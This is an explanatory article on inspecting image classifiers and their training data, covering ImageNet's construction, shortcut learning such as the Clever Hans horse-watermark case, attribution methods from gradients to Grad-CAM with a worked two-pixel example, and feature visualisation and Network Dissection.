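# Transparency in computer vision: how image classifiers and their training data can be inspected

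## How an image classifier is made, and what it would mean to see inside it

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a list of possible labels. It computes a score for every label and chooses the one with the highest score. To make a classifier, programmers choose a general form of computation with many adjustable numbers, collect pictures that people have already labelled, and let an automatic procedure adjust the numbers until the classifier's answers mostly agree with the labels. They do not write the scoring rules themselves. The resulting classifier can be very accurate, but nobody can tell just by looking at it why it labelled a particular photograph "cat". Transparency in computer vision covers attempts to open such systems to inspection, along with the pictures and categories used to make them.

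### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. In the usual format, each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A picture of 800 by 600 pixels therefore contains 1,440,000 numbers, and no single one of them shows whether the picture contains a cat. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), points out that all the pixels change when the camera moves, and that cats can be curled up, half hidden, badly lit or against backgrounds that match their fur. Recognising a cat has no obvious step-by-step procedure, as sorting a list does, so the field turned to learning from examples.

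The simplest classifier of this kind multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, using a separate set of weights for each label. Li and colleagues give an example with three labels and a picture of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, with an added constant of 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. Other weights give −96.8 for "cat" and about 61 for "ship". The classifier chooses "dog" because it has the highest score, which means the weights are bad if the picture was of a cat.

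This toy classifier needs no separate explanation because we can see each part of its score, and the parts add up to the total. The second pixel contributed 300.3 of the 437.9 points, and the fourth contributed nothing. But a classifier like this compares the entire picture with one template per label, which is far too crude for real photographs.

Practical classifiers stack many such steps, with a non-linear operation between them. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes one, small by present standards, in enough detail to follow a photograph all the way through. The photograph enters as a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each a patch of weights 7 pixels square and three colours deep. The computer lays a filter over one spot in the picture, multiplies and sums as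 in the toy example, then moves two pixels along and repeats. This produces a new grid of numbers, which are high wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Intermediate numbers like these are called the network's activations.

Next the network replaces every negative activation with zero, keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and evens out the contrast between grids, which leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55. Four more layers each do similar things to the output of the layer below, reducing the photograph to 9,216 numbers. Two further layers combine all of these numbers, and the last layer produces one score per label. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become roughly 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001.

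Once the network sets negative values to zero and passes on only local maxima, each pixel's contribution depends on the values of the others. The final score can then no longer be divided among the pixels in one obvious way, as it could in the toy example.

### Fitting the weights

Before training, the weights carry no information. Training adjusts them to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "cat" and the network gave it a probability of 0.13, the loss is about 2.0, compared with 0.01 for a probability of 0.99. An algorithm called backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction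 that lowers the loss. Zeiler and Fergus did this in batches of 128 pictures, going through 1.3 million labelled photographs 70 times, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

That procedure trains the classifier only to agree with the labels, using any pattern in the pixels that improves agreement. The procedure doesn't specify features such as ears or whiskers, but the classifier still learns recognisable patterns. When Zeiler and Fergus traced strong activations back to the parts of the picture that caused them, they found corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

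Their classifier is a convolutional network, the type that dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. According to lecturers at Georgia Tech, the sliding filters in such networks build in the assumption that nearby pixels matter more than distant ones, and that distant parts of a picture can affect each other only after several layers. Vision transformers, which have taken over since 2021 according to *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), drop that assumption. They cut the picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, but they need more training data. The original vision transformer paper, as quoted by lecturers at METU, a technical university in Ankara, reports that transformers trained on mid-sized datasets did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks, and that scale made up for the missing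 assumption only with 14 to 300 million images.

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from text found with pictures on the web instead of from labels written for training. OpenAI collected about 400 million of these image-text pairs and trained one network for images and another for text, so that a picture and its own caption end up with similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, the user types in candidate labels, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a bird", and picks the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Li, Adeli and colleagues, in *Vision + Language (and Foundation Models)* (2026), report that CLIP used this way matched a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, without using any of ImageNet's labels. They rightly add that "no labels" is a bit misleading. People wrote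 the captions, though not to train a classifier.

### Where the labelled pictures come from

ImageNet also supplied the 1.3 million photographs in Zeiler and Fergus's experiment, and it remains the standard example of a training set. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, set out to illustrate the nouns of English with hundreds of clean photographs each. They did not draw up the list of nouns themselves. They took it from WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges about 80,000 noun sets in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. (WordNet also has nouns for kinds of people, which later drew the heaviest criticism.)

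For each noun the team then queried several image search engines. A search for "whippet" returned at most a thousand or so pictures, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidates per noun on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted the pictures. Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidates, and picked out the pictures that contained the object, no matter how cluttered the scene was or how much of the object was hidden. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several voted on each picture. The number of votes needed depended on the noun. Deng and colleagues had at least ten people judge an initial sample of pictures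 for each noun, and used the results to estimate how far to trust a given pattern of votes. After a single "yes" vote, a candidate picture for "cat" was 85% likely to be correct, but one for "Burmese cat" was only 69% likely to be, so Burmese cats needed more votes. For some nouns, no picture won a majority, and the team took this as a sign that the thing was hard to photograph. An independent group checked a sample of the finished categories and found that 99.7% of the pictures were correct.

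The full dataset had 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts, according to Yang, Qinami and colleagues in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). Most research used a subset of 1,431,167 images in 1,000 categories, because the annual ImageNet challenge used it. The challenge began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Birchfield reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

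### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The 99.7% figure measures whether the pictures fit their labels, not what else is in them. A thousand correctly labeled photographs of cows may nearly all show cows standing on grass, and then a classifier can score well on "cow" by detecting grass. It will also do well in testing if the test photographs came from the same search engines, but it fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Grass here is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

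The cow example is hypothetical, but Zeiler and Fergus found a real grass detector in the fifth layer of their network. The pictures that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common until the researchers traced the activation back to the grass in the background, not the objects in front. The detector was not necessarily a shortcut, since the network might have put little weight on it when choosing a label, but it shows that training can produce a grass detector without anyone asking for one.

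Test scores alone cannot show how a classifier works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may work in radically different ways, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. Different test pictures can distinguish the two models, if someone thinks of the right ones. Li and colleagues use ObjectNet, a dataset of familiar categories photographed from odd viewpoints, to illustrate how poorly training on ImageNet carries over to other datasets. A drop in accuracy on new pictures is a warning, but it doesn't identify which cue caused it.

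### What there is to see

People who complain that a classifier is a "black box" may mean different things. One possible complaint is that its computation is too long to follow. Anyone with the model file can print every weight, but a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and as Molnar writes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, a human has no chance of following them all.

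The data and the categories can be opaque too, and studying the model's weights does not fix that. The dataset's makers chose the nouns, the search engines and the voting rule, but a user who downloads the finished model sees none of those choices. Someone who also had the dataset would need more than five months without stopping to look at every picture in ImageNet for one second each, and over twelve years to do the same for CLIP's 400 million pairs.

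People also decide how to use a classifier's output. When it returns 0.87, a person or institution decides whether that score is high enough and what happens next. Yang and colleagues mention face recognition in surveillance cameras, where errors can make a person more likely to be unfairly suspected of a crime. They also note that accurate datasets and models can still be used maliciously. A suspect could have a complete account of the network's arithmetic and still not know which threshold the police applied, or that a classifier was involved at all.

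There are two broad ways to explain a classifier's computation. A post hoc explanation is computed for a finished model that was not designed to give one. The alternative is to build the explanation in by restricting training to models that people can read, such as short decision trees. In Molnar's example for images, the classifier finds the most similar images in the training set, returns their most common label, and shows those images as the complete reason for its answer. A readable method can still perform poorly, and this one works very badly if it measures similarity pixel by pixel. Li and colleagues show three altered copies of one portrait, one partly blocked out, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, that are all equally far from the original by that measure.

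The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp, as Molnar concedes. In a linear model, multiplying each input by its weight and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which most people classify as a post hoc method.

Explanations also differ in scope. Local explanations account for one prediction, while global explanations account for the model's behaviour in general. In the four-pixel toy model, the 300.3 points from the second pixel explain one answer, but the weight of 1.3 used to calculate them applies to every picture. Getting from local explanations to a global one is much harder in a deep network. Even if a hundred individual predictions have sensible explanations, the model may still rely on a shortcut for another.

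The most important property of an explanation in what follows is faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes. People easily confuse this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. If the cow classifier actually relies on grass, a map that highlights the cow will look convincing even though it is false, and the correct map, which highlights the grass, will look like a malfunction. Since nobody knows in advance which cue a real network uses, a viewer's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Yet Barez and colleagues find that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing.

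Researchers have approached this in five ways. Some compute attribution maps, or saliency maps, which give each pixel or region a number for its importance to one prediction. Others try to find which patterns the units inside the network, or combinations of them, respond to. Advocates of interpretable design want classifiers built so that people can read the reasons for a prediction directly instead of reconstructing them afterwards. Critics of datasets start with the images, the labels and the list of categories. Auditors test the system from outside, usually breaking down the results by group, place or condition, and ask its makers to disclose how they built it.

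## Showing which pixels mattered: the case for attribution maps

Software usually displays an attribution map as a heatmap laid over the photograph. The map covers only one model, one photograph and one label, but that is often what someone puzzled by a classifier's answer wants.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that people who must act on a prediction usually know something about the subject, and can use that knowledge to accept or reject the prediction if they can see what it was based on. One of their examples is a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. Explanations of single posts gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about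 atheism. Users could not have learned from the accuracy figure alone that the classifier relied on such words.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a similar fault in a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each word from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right at test time. The attribution maps had high values on faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctor pictures showed men while 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. The researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained classifier got 90% right on a more balanced test set.

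Attribution also works on finished models, so nobody has to redesign the classifier or accept lower accuracy to get an explanation. An earlier technique, class activation mapping, required rebuilding and retraining the network, which raised the classification error by about three percentage points in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison. All of these benefits depend on the maps being faithful, which researchers have since tested with mixed results.

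The methods differ in what they count as importance, and a function of two inputs is enough to show how:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂

Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" depends on the brightness of two pixels. The score is 0 when both pixels are black (brightness 0) and 3 when both have brightness 1. Lighting only the first pixel raises the score from 0 to 1. The other two points appear only when both pixels are lit, so there is no obvious way to divide them between the pixels. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods is about how to assign credit for joint effects like this one.

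### Changing or removing one pixel

The simplest method is the input gradient. Training uses backpropagation to find how the loss responds to each weight, and the same procedure can find how a label's score responds to each pixel. In the example, where x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 + 2x₂ = 3 and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2x₁ = 2, so the attribution is (3, 2). For a real photograph, one backward pass gives a number for every pixel.

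A gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in the input, so it can mislead where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though that input is the only reason the output isn't zero.

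Occlusion makes a large change instead. Zeiler and Fergus covered one patch of a photograph at a time and recorded how the score changed. In the example, blacking out pixel 1 leaves f(0, 1) = 0, a loss of 3 points, and blacking out pixel 2 leaves f(1, 0) = 1, a loss of 2. These losses match the gradient, (3, 2), because f is linear in each pixel when the other stays fixed. On the function that levels off, occlusion gives 1 and the gradient gives 0.

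Occlusion is slow because the network must run again for every patch, and it requires choosing what to replace the hidden pixels with. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, point out that a black square has sharp edges, which may themselves be features of some label.

The attributions from both methods add up to 5 points, but the score is only 3. Two of the score's points depend on both pixels, so removing either pixel removes them, and each pixel gets credit for both points. The attributions are correct in that the score falls by 3 without pixel 1 and by 2 without pixel 2, but they can't be read as shares of the score.

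### Dividing up the score

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted shares. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. For photographs they use a black image. The method brightens the baseline in a straight line until it becomes the photograph, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. With x for the photograph, x′ for the baseline and t for the fraction of the journey completed, pixel i receives

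(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, both pixels have brightness t at point t on the line. The gradient for pixel 1 is 1 + 2t, which averages 2 along the line, and the gradient for pixel 2 is 2t, which averages 1. The attribution is therefore (2, 1), which adds up to 3. In practice, a computer takes 20 to 300 steps along the line and sums the results, which Sundararajan and colleagues found accurate to within 5%.

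The completeness axiom requires the shares attributed to the pixels to sum to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline, F(x) − F(x′). This is most clearly useful where the score itself matters, as when a model sets an insurance premium and the customer wants to know where each part of the price came from. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of each attribution. With completeness, an attribution of 2 means two points of the score, rather than just more importance than an attribution of 1.

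The linearity axiom requires that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions be the same weighted sum of their attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a practical reason for this: people often combine several classifiers by voting, and the explanation of the vote should then be the weighted sum of the classifiers' explanations. For the example function, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) for x₁ alone and (1, 1) for 2x₁x₂, which add up to (2, 1), its attributions for the whole function. Gradients and occlusion are linear too, since both give (1, 0) and (2, 2) for the two terms and (3, 2) for the whole function, so the only axiom they fail is completeness.

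Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned to axioms because no test they could think of would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the picture. If a map highlights the background, the method may be wrong, or the classifier may really be using the background. Axioms avoid that problem because they can be checked by proof, but they guarantee less than they seem to. Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs, so (3, 0) and (1, 2) are complete as well. Later theorems also limit what even methods that satisfy both axioms can guarantee.

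Shapley values divide the score by a different route. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where players join a team one by one and each player is credited with what the team gains on their arrival. Since the gain depends on who is already there, the method averages over all possible orders. If pixel 1 arrives first it adds 1 and pixel 2 then adds 2. If pixel 2 arrives first it adds nothing, and pixel 1 then adds 3. The averages are 2 for pixel 1 and 1 for pixel 2, the same as for Integrated Gradients. For M inputs, the formula is

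φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly that set arrives before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties together: the numbers sum to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number doesn't fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every context. The proof assumes an agreed definition of an absent input. A classifier can't run on a photograph with missing pixels, so SHAP uses the expected output given the pixels that are present, which software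 has to approximate. Software also has to approximate the sum over all the orders in which pixels can be added, since, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, a 100 by 100 pixel picture has 10,000 factorial orders.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from zero to their actual values. The researchers admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

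The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline for the two-pixel function is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the score to divide is 3 − 1 = 2, and both methods give (0, 2). Pixel 2 now gets all the credit, even though the model and the picture haven't changed. Integrated Gradients also gives zero to any pixel that equals its baseline, so with a black baseline, it can never mark the perfectly black pixels of a black cat as important.

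### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs nothing from the classifier except its answers. For a photograph it goes through the following steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of super-pixels greyed out, and run the classifier on all of them.
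3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which super-pixels are visible, using only a small number of them.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight for closeness and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues showed the ten most important super-pixels, and each explanation of a large network took about ten minutes.

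The two-pixel function has four possible copies, with scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3. With equal weights, the best linear fit has coefficients (2, 1). As the weights concentrate on the copies nearest the original, the coefficients move towards (3, 2), the same result as occlusion. The user's choice of what counts as "near" therefore determines how much credit each pixel gets for the joint points. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights were a rule of thumb, and derived the one set of weights for which the regression returns Shapley values.

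Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't express some explanations. If a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", for example, no selection of patches will explain why, because the whole picture has that tone.

### Working back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, uses the network's internal structure. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score and pass it backwards, layer by layer, so that every layer holds the same total. A unit k with relevance Rₖ shares it among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

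relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to k. If a unit has relevance 6 and its inputs contributed 4 and −1, it passes back 8 and −2. When the contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum produces very large numbers, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies such a version to microscope images of tissue and shows evidence for the label in red and evidence against it in blue.

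To apply LRP to the two-pixel function, someone must first write the function as a network and choose a rule for the multiplication. A rule that splits the product's relevance equally gives (2, 1), while one that passes it all to pixel 2 gives (1, 2). Both preserve the total. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions allow many solutions. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize the method for this and construct two networks that compute the same function but get different LRP maps.

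Grad-CAM stops partway back. A late layer of a convolutional network holds a stack of small grids, called channels, and each one has high values where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last such layer because its patterns are recognisable parts of objects and its grids still record where they are. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the label's score over all the cells in that channel:

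wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here y is the score before softmax, Aᵏ is the grid of channel k, and Z is the number of cells. It then adds up the grids using these weights and replaces negative values with zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM's last step sets negative cells to zero, because they probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object the label named. In the networks tested, the map had 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. The map is coarse, but it depends on the label. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the sharper pixel-level methods of the time gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog", while Grad-CAM highlighted the animal named.

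If the example's two pixels are two cells in a single channel, their gradients of 3 and 2 average to 2.5, and the Grad-CAM map is (2.5, 2.5). Averaging removes the difference between their gradients, so information about location comes only from where each channel is active.

| Method | Question it answers | Result for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How fast does the score change if this pixel changes slightly? | (3, 2) |
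| Occlusion | How much of the score goes if this pixel alone goes? | (3, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | How much does this pixel add as the whole picture fades in from the baseline? | (2, 1) |
| Shapley values | How much does this pixel add on average, over all orders of arrival? | (2, 1) |
| LIME | What is this pixel's coefficient in a simple model fitted to altered copies? | Between (2, 1) and (3, 2) |
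| LRP | How much of the score flows back to this pixel under a given rule? | Depends on the network and the rule |
| Grad-CAM | Where are the channels active that raise this label's score? | (2.5, 2.5) |

Occlusion suits someone who wants to know what will happen if they crop out pixel 1, since the score will fall by 3. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the pixel 2 points, which doesn't match any single edit, because removing pixel 1 lowers the score by 3 if pixel 2 is lit and by 1 if it is dark. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of these methods that all of them rest on assumptions, and that asking which of two maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They want researchers to publish the baseline and the other choices along with the heatmap, and readers seem to need at least that much.

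### The horse and the watermark

The best-known success of attribution maps involves pictures of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image patches and applies a linear classifier to the result. The deep network was clearly better overall, with an average precision of 72.12% against 59.99%, but the two were almost level on horses, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

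For horse pictures, the deep network's LRP maps had their highest values on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were highest in the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. The researchers then checked the collection and found that about a fifth of its horse pictures had similar tags and came from the same horse-themed website. People had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

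Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the older classifier labelled it "horse". The map indicated where to look, but the edits make the case convincing because they show, without relying on LRP, that the tag changed the older classifier's answer.

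They suggest two causes: the older classifier computes separate summaries for eight areas of the picture, which makes a mark in a fixed place easy to pick up, and the collection was small and not very varied. The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. Given a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, it computed strong evidence against "boat" and labelled the picture "aeroplane".

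Clever Hans, the name in the paper's title, was a horse that people believed could do arithmetic. As *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* recounts, he was responding to tiny signals from his handler and audience. Models still commonly rely on similar unintended cues. A more recent review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, reports that hospital identifiers and scanner properties influenced medical imaging models.

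Somebody had to look at the right map to notice the tag, and nobody can look carefully at thousands of maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups. It computes an LRP map for every picture in a category and shrinks the maps to a common size, here 20 by 20. It then links each map to the few others most like it, forming a network. If the network fell into four separate clusters, a matrix computed from the links would have exactly four zero eigenvalues. Real clusters overlap a little, so the procedure looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

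SpRAy found four clusters among the older classifier's horse maps. Maps in one cluster centred on a horse and rider, those in another on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings, and those in the last two on the copyright tag, with one cluster for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. Sorting the photographs instead of the maps did not reveal these groups, because the tag covers very few pixels.

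SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they checked its maps by hand. The network accepts only square images, so their software had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Photographs of aeroplanes mostly have sky at the edges, so the padding became a band of plain blue. The network had learned to use this band as evidence for "aeroplane", and its output changed strongly when the researchers padded the images differently. This is arguably the more important find, since the fault was in the better classifier and came from the researchers' own preparation of the data. Still, a person had to recognise what each cluster meant, and a success like this doesn't show how often maps fail to reveal shortcuts.

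### Many maps, finer maps and sufficient pixels

SpRAy groups maps by where the important pixels are, so images with the same watermark in different corners would end up in several clusters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) instead groups attribution by named parts of the image. A second model outlines parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark" in every picture, and the method then averages the attribution within each part and ranks the parts across the whole set.

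Hinns and Martens tested this by training classifiers to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. When 10% of the zebra pictures had one, the watermark's average rank among twelve parts was 9.74, near the bottom. At 15% it was 4.98, second only to the eyes, and at 25% it was 2.27, the highest. Accuracy was a much weaker sign of the problem, since at 25%, adding watermarks to the test pictures changed it by only 3.6 percentage points. When every zebra picture in training had a watermark, the classifier labelled all the test pictures without one "horse". The result is encouraging for anyone who suspects a particular shortcut, but Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of parts, and an artefact that nobody thinks to name may not appear in the ranking.

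Stretching a small Grad-CAM map over a photograph makes sense only if each cell depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther recently tested this by changing the photograph step by step until the activation at one cell disappeared, and recording which pixels had changed. In a 101-layer network, some cells depended on a bear's ear or head, as expected, but others depended on most of the animal and the background too. In deep face recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face. A highlighted corner in a Grad-CAM map may therefore reflect something in the middle of the picture.

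Their own method, FAME, makes the same kind of change to lower a label's score, and uses the size of the change at each pixel as the map. It avoids the stretching, but they blur the map to make it readable, which makes it less precise. They tested FAME on convolutional networks and left vision transformers for future work.

In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) cover transformers and look for pixels that are sufficient to keep the output unchanged. Occlusion can miss these pixels when they are redundant. For example, if a function returns the larger of two inputs and both are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so occlusion scores both as 0, even though either alone is enough to keep the output at 1. The same could happen with a photograph that contains two clear views of a dog.

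Their method, SEAMS, searches for a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Pixels with a value of 1 stay as they are, and a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a distorted copy of the same photograph replaces the rest. The program adjusts the mask over 2,000 rounds to minimise

average of ‖g(altered picture) − g(original)‖² + λα

where g is the output to preserve, α is the share of the picture that the mask may keep, and λ sets the price of keeping more. The output can be the probability of a label or one of the lists of numbers inside a transformer, and different choices lead to different masks for the same photograph. Trędowicz and colleagues also found that different types of network often need different pixels even when the masks preserve their outputs about equally well, so a map made for one classifier is a poor guide to another. And "sufficient" here means sufficient with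 that particular filling around the kept pixels. The blurred copy still shows the rough layout of the scene, which the classifier can use as well.

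## Reading the features inside the network: the case for internal inspection

An ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses this mistake to show that attribution maps locate the important pixels but don't identify what the network detected in them. A standard attribution map highlighted the middle of the picture, but the network could have been responding to the spacesuit, the ground or an outline that resembles a shovel.

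A finer saliency map would not help much, because several properties can occupy the same pixels, as a zebra's stripes, colours and shape do. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add that finding out how much ears matter to the label "cat" would require comparing maps of many cats by eye.

Advocates of internal inspection study the network's activations between the input pixels and the output score. Zeiler and Fergus had an early success with this approach when they found a unit that detects grass. They were partly lucky that the unit matched something with an English name.

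### What a unit responds to

In a convolutional network, a unit (also called a neuron) usually means one channel, the grid of activations that a single filter produces. The easiest way to study a unit is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that activate the unit most. But these photographs contain many things besides the pattern the unit responds to. If they all show dogs on lawns, the unit might detect dogs, fur or grass.

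Feature visualisation creates a picture that strongly activates a unit, instead of searching for one. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from random noise and compute how the unit's activation would respond to a small change in each pixel. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeat. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. Things that only accompany the unit's pattern in photographs should not appear, because adding them would not raise the activation.

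Without further constraints, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a real photograph. Blurring the picture at every step reduces this noise but also weakens genuine edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the picture at random before each step leaves only patterns that still activate the unit after small movements. Another option is to have a second network, trained on real photographs, generate the picture. This gives the most realistic results, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator.

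Researchers can check optimised images against the photographs that activate a unit, and vice versa. For one unit, the optimised image had two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly detected fur. The photographs that activated it supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *Feature Visualization* concludes from such cases that single units may be the wrong things to interpret.

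Both methods leave a person to decide what the pictures have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replace that judgement with a measurement. They merged several datasets in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and other things, and added colour names, to get a collection with nearly 1,200 concepts. For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the collection. It enlarges the unit's grid to the size of the photograph, marks the area above that level, and compares the marked area M with the area L that people outlined for each concept:

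overlap score = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

The program sums both counts over the whole collection before dividing. If a unit marks 100 pixels and "lamp" covers 200, with 50 in common, the score is 50/250 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

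People who looked at the top image patches accepted 71% of the program's labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, largely because the collection had few names for simple shapes and textures. A unit that detects something the collection has no name for gets a low score, even if it detects it consistently.

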